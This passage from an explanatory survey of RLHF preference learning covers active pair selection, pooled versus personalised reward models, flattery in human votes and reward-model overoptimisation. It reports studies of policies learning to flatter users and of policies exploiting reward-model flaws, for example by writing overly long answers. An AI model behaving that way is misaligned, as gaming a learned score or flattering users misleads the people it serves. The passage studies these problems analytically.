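Another 2026 experiment, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues), found that choosing the most uncertain pair can be worse than choosing at random. The researchers had 30 openly available language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, then tried nine rules for picking two of the 30 answers. A large language model judged most of the chosen pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. Separately, they used each dataset to train a policy with DPO, which they tested on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general requests.

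| Rule for picking the pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain result | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two answers that might be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin: the best and worst, after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS: one that might be best and one that might be worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
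| DeltaUCB: the largest gap in quality that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small model's answers, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Differences of less than about 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair made no clear difference to the reward model and made the policy worse. The rules that worked well for both chose pairs expected to differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB, for instance, uses an ensemble to estimate a range for each answer's score, then picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's.

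Melikidze and colleagues argue that close comparisons give DPO a weak and noisy signal. Double Thompson sampling is good at finding strong answers, but it then tends to pair them with each other, and the policy learns little from comparing two good answers. Asghari and colleagues may have got better results from uncertain pairs because they used them to improve the reward model, then trained the policy largely on pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. They also chose among answers from a single policy, whereas random pairs of answers from 30 different models already vary a lot.

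With DPO, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection, a reduction of only a third. The method also required answers from all 30 models for every prompt, so it reduced the number of judgements needed but not the amount of computing.

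DeltaQwen needed no judgements. It always labels the answer from a model with 32 billion weights as better than the answer from a model with 0.6 billion. This gave the best policy in the table, mostly because of one test of general requests, but by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained only on answers from the same two models may mostly learn to tell those models apart. DeltaQwen also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

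Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also fail when the comparisons collected don't reduce that uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, one of which is better than the other two. An existing method encourages the policy to try answers whose value relative to the good one is uncertain. The policy therefore concentrates on the two bad answers, and the labeller keeps comparing them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the method can stay stuck for an exponentially long time. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version, so that each comparison measures the change that the policy is making.

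### Choosing the whole set in advance

These methods need a reward model to guide them, and most update it while the labels come in. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose the comparisons from the starting policy's answers before anyone has labelled them. They prove that the harm from limited data, for a policy trained with DPO on *n* comparisons, is roughly proportional to

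$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\right)$$

The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs vary in each direction training could move the policy, and *I* measures how much an error in that direction would change the policy's answers. The trace, tr, adds up the harm over all directions, as the sum of two terms did in the earlier example. Computing the ideal design exactly would require the final policy, but the starting policy is a good substitute if training doesn't move it far.

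Han and colleagues tested their method for selecting comparisons in a simulation with 200 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and 12 features. The shortfall from the best possible policy was 4 to 44% smaller than with one earlier selection method, and 58 to 61% smaller than with another. Picking the answers that the starting policy was most likely to produce worked poorly, because they weren't the most informative ones to compare.

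Han and colleagues then ran two tests with real language models. In the first, with only 175 comparisons of film-review continuations, the selected sets gave a better balance between positive sentiment and staying close to the starting model. The second used Bai and colleagues' dataset of 160,800 pairs, which people had already labelled. Han and colleagues trained policies on a selected 50% or 60% of these pairs, and GPT-4.1 preferred their answers more often than those of policies trained on the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs. This shows that some human comparisons are more useful than others, but using half of a dataset reduces the number of comparisons by much less than a factor of ten.

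The Laplace approximation, already used in preference models built from little data, can measure a reward model's uncertainty with less computation. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied it to only the last layer of a reward model, which has about 512 weights. This avoids the rapid growth in computation that limits Gaussian processes. On a ten-dimensional optimisation problem, a Gaussian-process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed all 4,000.

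For each prompt, the program picks a promising answer and then a second answer to compare it with. A setting called α controls whether the second is another strong answer (α = 1) or the one whose result against the first is most uncertain (α = 0). The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another reward model acted as the labeller.

| Training comparisons | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
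|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400, average of three runs | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500, one run | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Every set of selected comparisons beat random pairs on held-out accuracy. But the gain at 1,400 comparisons was only 3 to 4 percentage points, and the result at 3,500 comparisons comes from a single run in which the random baseline did worse than with less data. Cercola and colleagues suggest that looking for uncertain pairs matters less once the reward model has learned more. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy.

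In these four language-model experiments, the judgements came from other models or from an existing human dataset, not from people answering newly selected questions. The mini-golf study did put its selected questions to people, but it had only ten participants.

### When the person doesn't fit the model

A selection rule relies on its model of the person being roughly right. That model may be wrong because the person has no settled preferences, or chooses in a way the model can't represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, expected these problems to be common in moral judgements. They describe an earlier kidney-allocation study in which participants made 60 comparisons a day for ten days. For many participants, the weights that best explained their choices changed noticeably from one session to the next.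 On some repeated questions, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with such problems and fitted a linear model to between 5 and 50 comparisons from each. They tested two rules for choosing the comparisons against choosing at random. One rule selected the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%, and the other selected by information gain. Each setting used 50 simulated people, with 1,000 held-out comparisons per person.

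| What the simulated person did | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Made noisy judgements from fixed weights | Better, in one case after only 20 comparisons |
| Used slightly different weights for every question | About the same at almost every noise level |
| Changed to new weights, with five features | Often better again soon after the change |
| Changed to new weights after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | About the same or worse |
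| Followed a shallow decision tree | Slightly better with many features, the same or worse with few |

The rule based on 50% predictions was less robust. When the judgements were very noisy, it did no better than choosing questions at random, probably because a 50% prediction can mean either that the model hasn't learned about the pair or that the person finds it hard to judge.

A change of mind does more damage when questions are selected than when they are random, because each selected question depends on earlier answers. After 30 answers based on the old weights, the program asks about details that the new weights may have made irrelevant, while random questions keep covering all the features. Selection also helped less when the simulated people relied on features that the model didn't have. Accuracy fell and the advantage of selection shrank, since none of the available questions could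 reveal what was missing.

Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight, or letting the model include interactions between features and penalising those the data doesn't support. But a developer has to suspect a problem to choose the right fix. Including some random comparisons is an easy way to look for problems. If the model predicts a person's recent random comparisons less well than earlier ones, the person may have changed their mind. The random comparisons can also serve as the test set. Testing on selected comparisons would make the model look less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs, because the program selects pairs for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

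## What happens when the people who compare disagree?

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it. Developers fit it to everyone's comparisons at once, so when people have consistently different tastes, the score reflects an average that may suit few of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first. A system that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of people every time. If it gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time, everyone is disappointed about half the time. A system that adapted its answer to each person's preference could satisfy everyone.

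### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

With three or more options, pooled training can give the top score to an option that would lose a direct vote against another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that it ranks options by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an option wins against a randomly drawn opponent.

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by 55% to 45%, so its average win rate is 55%. Answer B loses to A but beats C every time, which gives it an average of 72.5%. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B on top:

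| Pair | What people choose | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The result follows because, as noted earlier, the fitted scores predict the same total number of wins for each option as it actually received. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it has more predicted wins. Ranking the options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

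Without C in the data, answer A would therefore score higher than B, even though nobody ranks C first. A would also score higher if labellers compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as either of the other pairs, with no change in anyone's opinion. In a real reward model, the options are kinds of answer, so the weak answers a policy writes can affect which of two good ones it later learns to prefer.

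Choosing B may be the right choice. Suppose everyone's best answer is worth 1 to them and their worst is worth 0. Answer A is then worth 0.55 on average. B's average is 0.45, from the people who like it most, plus 0.55 times its value to the others. B has the higher average if the majority values it at more than 0.18, which seems likely for a second choice. Borda counts favour options that many people find acceptable, which may suit a developer who can give only one answer. But the developer can't check whether B has the higher average, because the comparisons don't show whether it is worth 0.1 or 0.9 to the majority.

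Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread can reveal that people disagree, though it does not show who holds which view.

### How much average satisfaction pooling can cost

Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measures the possible loss. Each user has a utility *u* for every answer, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

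$$P(\text{user prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(A)-u(B)]\big)$$

The number κ says how reliably a difference in utility decides the choice. A training method's *distortion* is the worst-case value, over all possible populations, of

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the policy that is best for users on average.

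Suppose κ is 10. For 30% of users, answer A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 70%, B is worth 0.1 and A is worth 0. The first group picks A practically every time, while the second picks B only 73% of the time because it hardly cares. A wins 49% of all comparisons, so B gets the slightly higher score, and a policy that simply maximises the score gives everyone B. Average utility is then 0.07, less than a quarter of the 0.30 that giving everyone A would achieve. The policy chooses badly because the pooled win rate reflects little of how much each group cares. Whitfill and Slocum tried to collect this missing information by asking for prices.

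No method can guarantee a distortion lower than about κ/2, or 5 in this example, and the approximation improves as κ grows. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's, without using a single list of scores. For the three answers above, it would choose A. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about κ even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with κ or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

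These are worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee can still do worse in a particular case. If the majority in the three-answer example valued B at 0.5, B would be worth 0.725 on average and A only 0.55, so ordinary pooling would do better than Nash learning. How much value pooling loses in practice depends on how much people disagree.

### What 50,000 votes reveal about disagreement

HUMAINE is an ongoing study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Participants talk to two unnamed language models about whatever matters to them. They then compare the two on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and pick an overall winner or declare a tie. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) analyses 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, from a pool of 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

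Prolific could predict about 66% of the winners from the conversations alone, using measures such as length, structure and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. Predictors based on sentence embeddings were right only about 59% of the time. Having a language model read both conversations side by side changed the result by about a point, even when the model also had the rater's past explanations. Another language model proposed new features after seeing which side had won. The features looked convincing, but they made the predictions 1.4 points worse when the model scored them without knowing the winner.

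The remaining third could reflect individual taste that these methods can't detect, or inconsistency in people who would choose differently on another day. Prolific doesn't call it noise, and plans to find out by giving the same people the same comparisons twice. It sees support for the limit in a separate calculation, where one underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in people's five ratings. The two figures may well be close by coincidence, because one is a share of variance and the other is a share of correct predictions. The limit also needn't apply to other data, since the main Skywork model exceeded it on Chatbot Arena.

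Age, country, education and ethnicity accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in their comments, and had almost no relation to how they reached a decision. Prolific sorted the decisions into three types. In about 42% of votes, the person rated the overall winner better on nearly every dimension. In 41%, one or more dimensions decided the vote and the rest were tied, and in 17% the person chose a model that they had rated worse on at least one dimension. People repeated their own pattern about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict.

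Demographics still affected rankings. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher among Americans than among Britons, and Claude Opus models ranked three to four places higher among Britons. Many mid-ranked models win close to half their contests against each other, so a difference between groups that hardly helps predict any one person's vote can move a model several places once thousands of people have voted. A developer who pools mostly American comparisons will therefore get a somewhat different reward model from one who pools mostly British ones.

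### The reward for flattery

The same votes can also be pooled across models, which can make a bad habit among voters look stronger than it is. Prolific estimated how much each feature of a conversation raised its odds of winning, first across all the votes together and then after adjusting for each model's overall strength. The table gives the odds ratio for an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature, where 1 means no effect.

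| Feature | All votes together | Allowing for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In an otherwise even contest, the more flattering side wins 57% of the time at the pooled odds ratio of 1.33 and 53% at the adjusted ratio of 1.12. On the logarithmic scale that reward models use, the pooled effect is about two and a half times the adjusted one. A reward model that learned the pooled effect would reward the policy too much for flattery, because a policy doesn't gain the other strengths of winning models by flattering people more.

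The pooled figure is higher than the adjusted one, so the models that scored as more flattering must on the whole have been the stronger ones. Prolific instead attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, which would make flattery look less successful. Either way, a small reward for flattery remains after the adjustment. The flattery scores came from a language model, so they may also reflect some ordinary warmth.

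People rewarded effectiveness more often than length or flattery. About 2.5 times as many conversations won by being more effective, without extra length or flattery, as won by being longer or more flattering but less effective.

### Eight numbers for a new person

The pooled score could be replaced by one model per user, but few people will make thousands of comparisons. Several recent methods share most of the model between users and fit only a few numbers to each. The score that user *u* would give an answer is

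$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)\cdot V\, w_u$$

where *e* is the answer's embedding, *V* is a table whose columns are directions in the embedding space, and *w* is a short list of weights for that user. With 4,096 numbers in the embedding and eight directions, *V* contains 32,768 numbers, which come from many users' comparisons. A new person needs only eight weights instead of 4,096.

Multiplying *e* by *V* turns each answer into eight features. Fitting the person's weights is then logistic regression on those features, as in a model of grant applications or food donations. The result is a small-data preference model with features learned by a large one. A rough fit takes about 160 comparisons, by the earlier rule of twenty per weight.

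Suppose there are just two directions, detail and warmth. One answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth.

| User's weights (detail, warmth) | Score of the detailed answer | Score of the warm answer | Chance of preferring the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Dislikes detail (−1, 0.5) | −2 | 0 | 12% |
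| Average of the two (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |

The average weights ignore detail altogether, though both users care about it more than about warmth.

Real directions don't have such labels. A developer can mix the columns of *V* and make the inverse change to everyone's weights without changing any prediction. An individual weight therefore has no fixed meaning, so a person can't correct it as they could the weight of a named factor.

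### Learning the directions from people who disagree

Barreto and colleagues call the learned directions *reward features*. Besides ordinary training data, their method needs only an anonymous number identifying who made each comparison. During training, the network learns the features and every rater's weights together. For a new user, the method keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights.

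They tested this on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using a Gemma model with two billion parameters. GPT-4 had scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The researchers created 120 artificial raters, each of which chose between answers according to a weighted sum of these scores, and gave the network only the choices.

When most raters cared mainly about one of the four qualities, the pooled model did well, because good answers tend to have all four. Fitting weights to new users gave a clear improvement only for the most unusual of three test users, who penalised one of the qualities. The researchers then created groups of raters with opposite tastes, so for every group that liked one quality and disliked another, a second group had the reverse preference. The pooled model now predicted no better than chance, while reward features predicted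 about as well as before. Methods that adapted a pooled model to the new user did better than chance but worse than reward features, probably because pooled training had done little to make the network represent qualities on which the raters' preferences cancelled out.

With ten comparisons from the new user, reward features predicted the preferences of two test users better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did with the same comparisons in their prompts. For the third test user, they did about as well. In another test, the raters cared about simple features such as length and the number of adjectives. The researchers fitted weights to 30 comparisons and used them to choose the best of 40 answers. For one test user, the chosen answer was better than the pooled model's choice 66% of the time, excluding ties.

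All these raters were programs with perfectly consistent preferences. Barreto and colleagues also used eight public reward models as raters. These do reflect human judgements, but the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority. These experiments show that the method can find individual preferences when those preferences are strong and fairly simple.

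*Low-Rank Reward Modeling* (Bose and colleagues, 2025), usually called LoRe, uses the same formula but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. If *V* has only one column, all users therefore rank answers the same way. To represent both people who like detail and people who dislike it, *V* needs two columns that point in opposite directions.

LoRe's published accuracies are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the network with extra brackets and quotation marks, so it could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Correcting this reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. Bose and colleagues indicated in correspondence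 that the bug had affected their figures.

### Small gains on real people

Two methods from 2026 try to make better use of the few comparisons each person provides. *Meta reward modelling*, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, looks for starting weights from which a small update works well for almost anyone. In each round of training, it does the following:

1. Take a user from the training set and divide that person's comparisons into a small part and a large one.
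2. Begin at the shared starting weights and take one training step on the small part.
3. Measure the loss of the updated weights on the large part.
4. Change the shared starting weights and the shared scoring functions so that this loss would have been lower.

The fourth step gives more weight to the users whom the model predicts worst. The method needs only two shared scoring functions, and adding more made little difference.

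Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a bell curve instead of a single point. Its centre describes what the person seems to like and its width how uncertain that is. Each comparison contributes a bell curve of its own, and the more certain ones count for more. The shared preference styles are bell curves too, and a user's weights depend on how close each style is to the user. If the styles that apply to a user disagree about a pair, the prediction moves towards 50%:

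$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Here μ is the weighted average of the different styles' score gaps, and *s*² is their variance. If one style gives a gap of 3 and an equally weighted one gives −1, then μ is 1 and *s*² is 4. The predicted chance is then 65%, compared with 73% for a gap of 1 without disagreement.

Both teams tested their methods on PRISM and on TL;DR, the judgements of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Half of the users were absent from the main training data and provided comparisons only for fitting their own weights. In TL;DR, each of these new users provided 50 comparisons, and the table gives the number that each training user provided. The accuracies are averages over training users and new users.

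| Dataset and amount of data per user | Researchers | Pooled model | LoRe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, about three conversations | Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| PRISM, about nine comparisons | Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | Cai and colleagues | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
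| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The new methods beat the pooled model by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% and 69.7% on TL;DR, but those versions used embeddings from a newer Skywork model, while the pooled model seems to have used the older one. The table gives their results with the older embeddings, so that the difference comes from the method. Accuracies in different rows can be compared only if they come from the same team, because Lee, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller network.

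The results were again more favourable to the variational method when the users were simulated. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of artificial users with very different tastes, it reached 95.3% and the pooled model 90.4%. The variational method's probabilities were also better calibrated on PRISM, with an average error of about 3 percentage points compared with 8 for the pooled model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per user, the two were about equally well calibrated.

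Cai and colleagues emphasise how well their method works for the users it predicts worst. On PRISM, one version averaged 38% accuracy for the worst tenth of users, compared with 36% without the search for good starting weights. Both figures are worse than guessing, but those users don't necessarily have unusual tastes. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had nine test comparisons, about as many as in Lee, Kweon and colleagues' version of PRISM, chance alone would bring the worst tenth's average down to about 37%.

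### Testing whether the weights are personal

A personalised method can beat a pooled model without having learned anything about individuals. It may simply be a better model of what people have in common. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two by writing each user's weights as

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

where the first term is the same for everyone and the second is the personal adjustment. After training, they set every personal adjustment to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

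One experiment used 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset with participants from five countries. The users had made a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing Skywork reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and a model that combined a shared part with personal adjustments predicted 67%. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from the shared part. Restricting the test to users with more than 200 comparisons made no difference, and neither did removing the penalty that kept the adjustments small.

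The researchers then fitted adjustments for 60 people who had not been in the training data.

| Comparisons from the new person | Shared weights only | With a personal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The adjustments never helped. With five or ten comparisons, they seem to have fitted mostly noise, though the differences are about as large as their margins of error.

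Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether their method had found nothing because it couldn't detect differences between users. They planted an artificial preference in PRISM's embeddings, with half of the users wanting more of some quality and half wanting less. With 15 comparisons per user, personal weights then predicted 88% of choices and shared weights 57%. So real users' preferences in these datasets can't have been as strong and simple as the planted one. They could still be weaker or more complicated, depend on the subject of the conversation, or involve qualities that the embeddings barely record. The embeddings came from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, and Barreto and colleagues' results suggest that such training can neglect the qualities on which people differ.

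Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reached a similar result in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They asked a language model to explain why a product or restaurant would suit a particular person, with a summary of that person in the prompt, and generated 64 versions of each explanation. Several personalised reward models then picked the version predicted to be closest to what the person had written. Replacing the user's fitted weights with another user's hardly changed the quality of the choices.

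Ma and colleagues' own ranker was a small network with 2.8 million weights that read the language model's embeddings. They trained it without labelled comparisons from the user, based on how closely each version matched a text that a real user had written. The table shows the average overlap in wording between the chosen version and the person's own text, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Labelled pairs from the user | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
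|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ranker | No | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL, which infers a user's position from past comparisons | Yes | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| GPO, which reads past examples before scoring | Yes | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| LoRe | Yes | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |

The ranker matched VPL, beat LoRe and two similar methods, and was slightly behind GPO. Ma and colleagues explain that the language model had already read about the user before writing, so all 64 versions were personalised and a reward model could add little. A written description can therefore partly replace a fitted list of weights. The comparison pairs came from the overlap scores, with up to eight past texts per user, so the experiment doesn't test what people's own judgements would have added.

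### A benchmark of personal needs

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user needs. It has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that matter to the person who asked. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human annotators gave the answers that cover the points more than 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the person's needs and the others less than 1.5, but gave both high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

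| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion weights | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Pooled model trained on the same data | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

Two of the personalised methods clearly beat the pooled model on lifestyle and society. But Skywork, which had no information about the user, matched or beat them. Differences in general quality may have helped Skywork, because the answers that missed the personal points also scored lower for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against about 4.9). Gemini 3 Flash may have had a different advantage, because it had written all the answers.

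Each user in the benchmark appears with only one question, which isn't ideal for methods that fit weights, so the researchers had to adapt those methods. The benchmark also measures something different from taste. Knowing that someone prefers short answers doesn't reveal that they are asking about a museum because they use a wheelchair. A model has to get that information from the person's history or by asking them.

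### When the individual likes to be flattered

A model that learns individual preferences may learn some that a developer would rather not serve. Cai and colleagues warn that fitting each user can reinforce biases and reduce exposure to other views, and that a reward model fitted to a narrow set of judgements is easier to exploit because its mistakes are larger. A preference for flattery is a likely problem. HUMAINE's voters favoured flattery slightly on average, and some people presumably favour it much more than others. A pooled model applies the average preference to everyone, while a personal one would reward flattery most for the users who most like being agreed with. With only ten comparisons, it could also do this for someone who happened to choose the more agreeable answer a few times.

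No one in these studies measured whether personal weights increase flattery. The shared part need not reward flattery. Eldagla and colleagues compared the scoring direction of the Skywork model with a direction representing sycophancy, and the two pointed clearly away from each other. The shared direction they learned from Community Alignment had no clear relation to sycophancy. These measurements are rough because the direction for a concept can depend on which language model wrote the examples used to define it.

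Barreto and colleagues suggest limiting either the features or the weights to keep personalisation within accepted norms. For instance, developers could find the direction that best represents flattery, remove it from the part of the score that varies between users, and fix its weight at zero or below for everyone. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a shared safety model that can override the personal score. Either way, the developer has to decide which preferences users may set for themselves, and can't get the answer from comparisons.

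## What goes wrong when a system is optimised against a learned score?

When a policy trains on a reward model's scores, its answers usually improve at first. Then their true quality levels off, and it can fall while the scores keep rising. *Overoptimisation* is the regime in which the quality a proxy was meant to measure falls as the proxy score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

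### From twenty options to every possible text

Suppose a proxy's score for each option is the option's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This proxy puts 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is respectable for a reward model. Its errors average zero over all the options, but the option with the highest score probably has a positive error, because the error helped it come first. In a list of 20 options, the winner scores 2.6 on average, of which 1.3 is true value and 1.3 is error.

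The score is too optimistic, but choosing by it still helps. The option with the highest score is 1.3 better than one picked at random, while the best of the 20 would be 1.9 better. Gao and colleagues show that with errors like these, true value always rises with the score, so a longer list can only improve the choice. Something other than these errors must therefore explain why quality eventually falls.

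One possible cause is a rare, large error. Suppose the proxy gives one answer in 1,000 a score of 10 when its true value is −2. A list of 20 answers has a 2% chance of including such an answer. A search through 10,000 will almost certainly find one and rank it first.

*Best-of-n selection* is a search of this kind. A program samples *n* answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation, and we can express its strength as a KL divergence from the original policy:

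$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from how selection changes the probability of each answer. An answer that scores higher than a share *u* of the policy's answers becomes *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With *n* = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.8.

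| Answers searched | KL divergence | Chance of finding a flawed answer | Winner's true value if there were no flaw | Winner's true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | Nearly 100% | 2.7 | −2.0 |

The proxy is the same in every row, and its flaw would barely show up in a test on random pairs. The flaw does damage only when a search is extensive enough to find it.

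Reinforcement learning can move further from the original policy than best-of-n, which only picks among answers that policy wrote. If the policy writes a flawed answer that gets a high reward, training makes similar answers more likely, and later updates build on that change. After many updates, the policy may write text quite unlike anything the labellers compared. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and keep rewarding length even when answers become longer than people want. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

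Ranking a fixed list avoids most of this, because nobody changes the options to suit the score. Funding the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 grant applications makes each of them ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw, a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. But if applicants learn the formula and rewrite their proposals to score well on it, the funder has the same problem as an RLHF developer.

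### The curves that OpenAI measured in 2022

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

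With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At *d* = 5, the gain is zero. Halving β doubles the highest gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which the decline begins. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

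Larger proxies had a lower β, so the policy could go further before its answers got worse. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times brought no improvement. A larger policy had less to gain because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

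Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n at a much higher KL divergence. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure the amount of optimisation in the same way for both methods, and a KL limit that is safe for one may be wrong for the other.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

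Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. They point out a second gap, between the labels and what people really want, which this design can't detect. If labellers prefer an answer that only looks correct, even a perfect proxy for their choices would reward it.

### How much improvement a dataset can support

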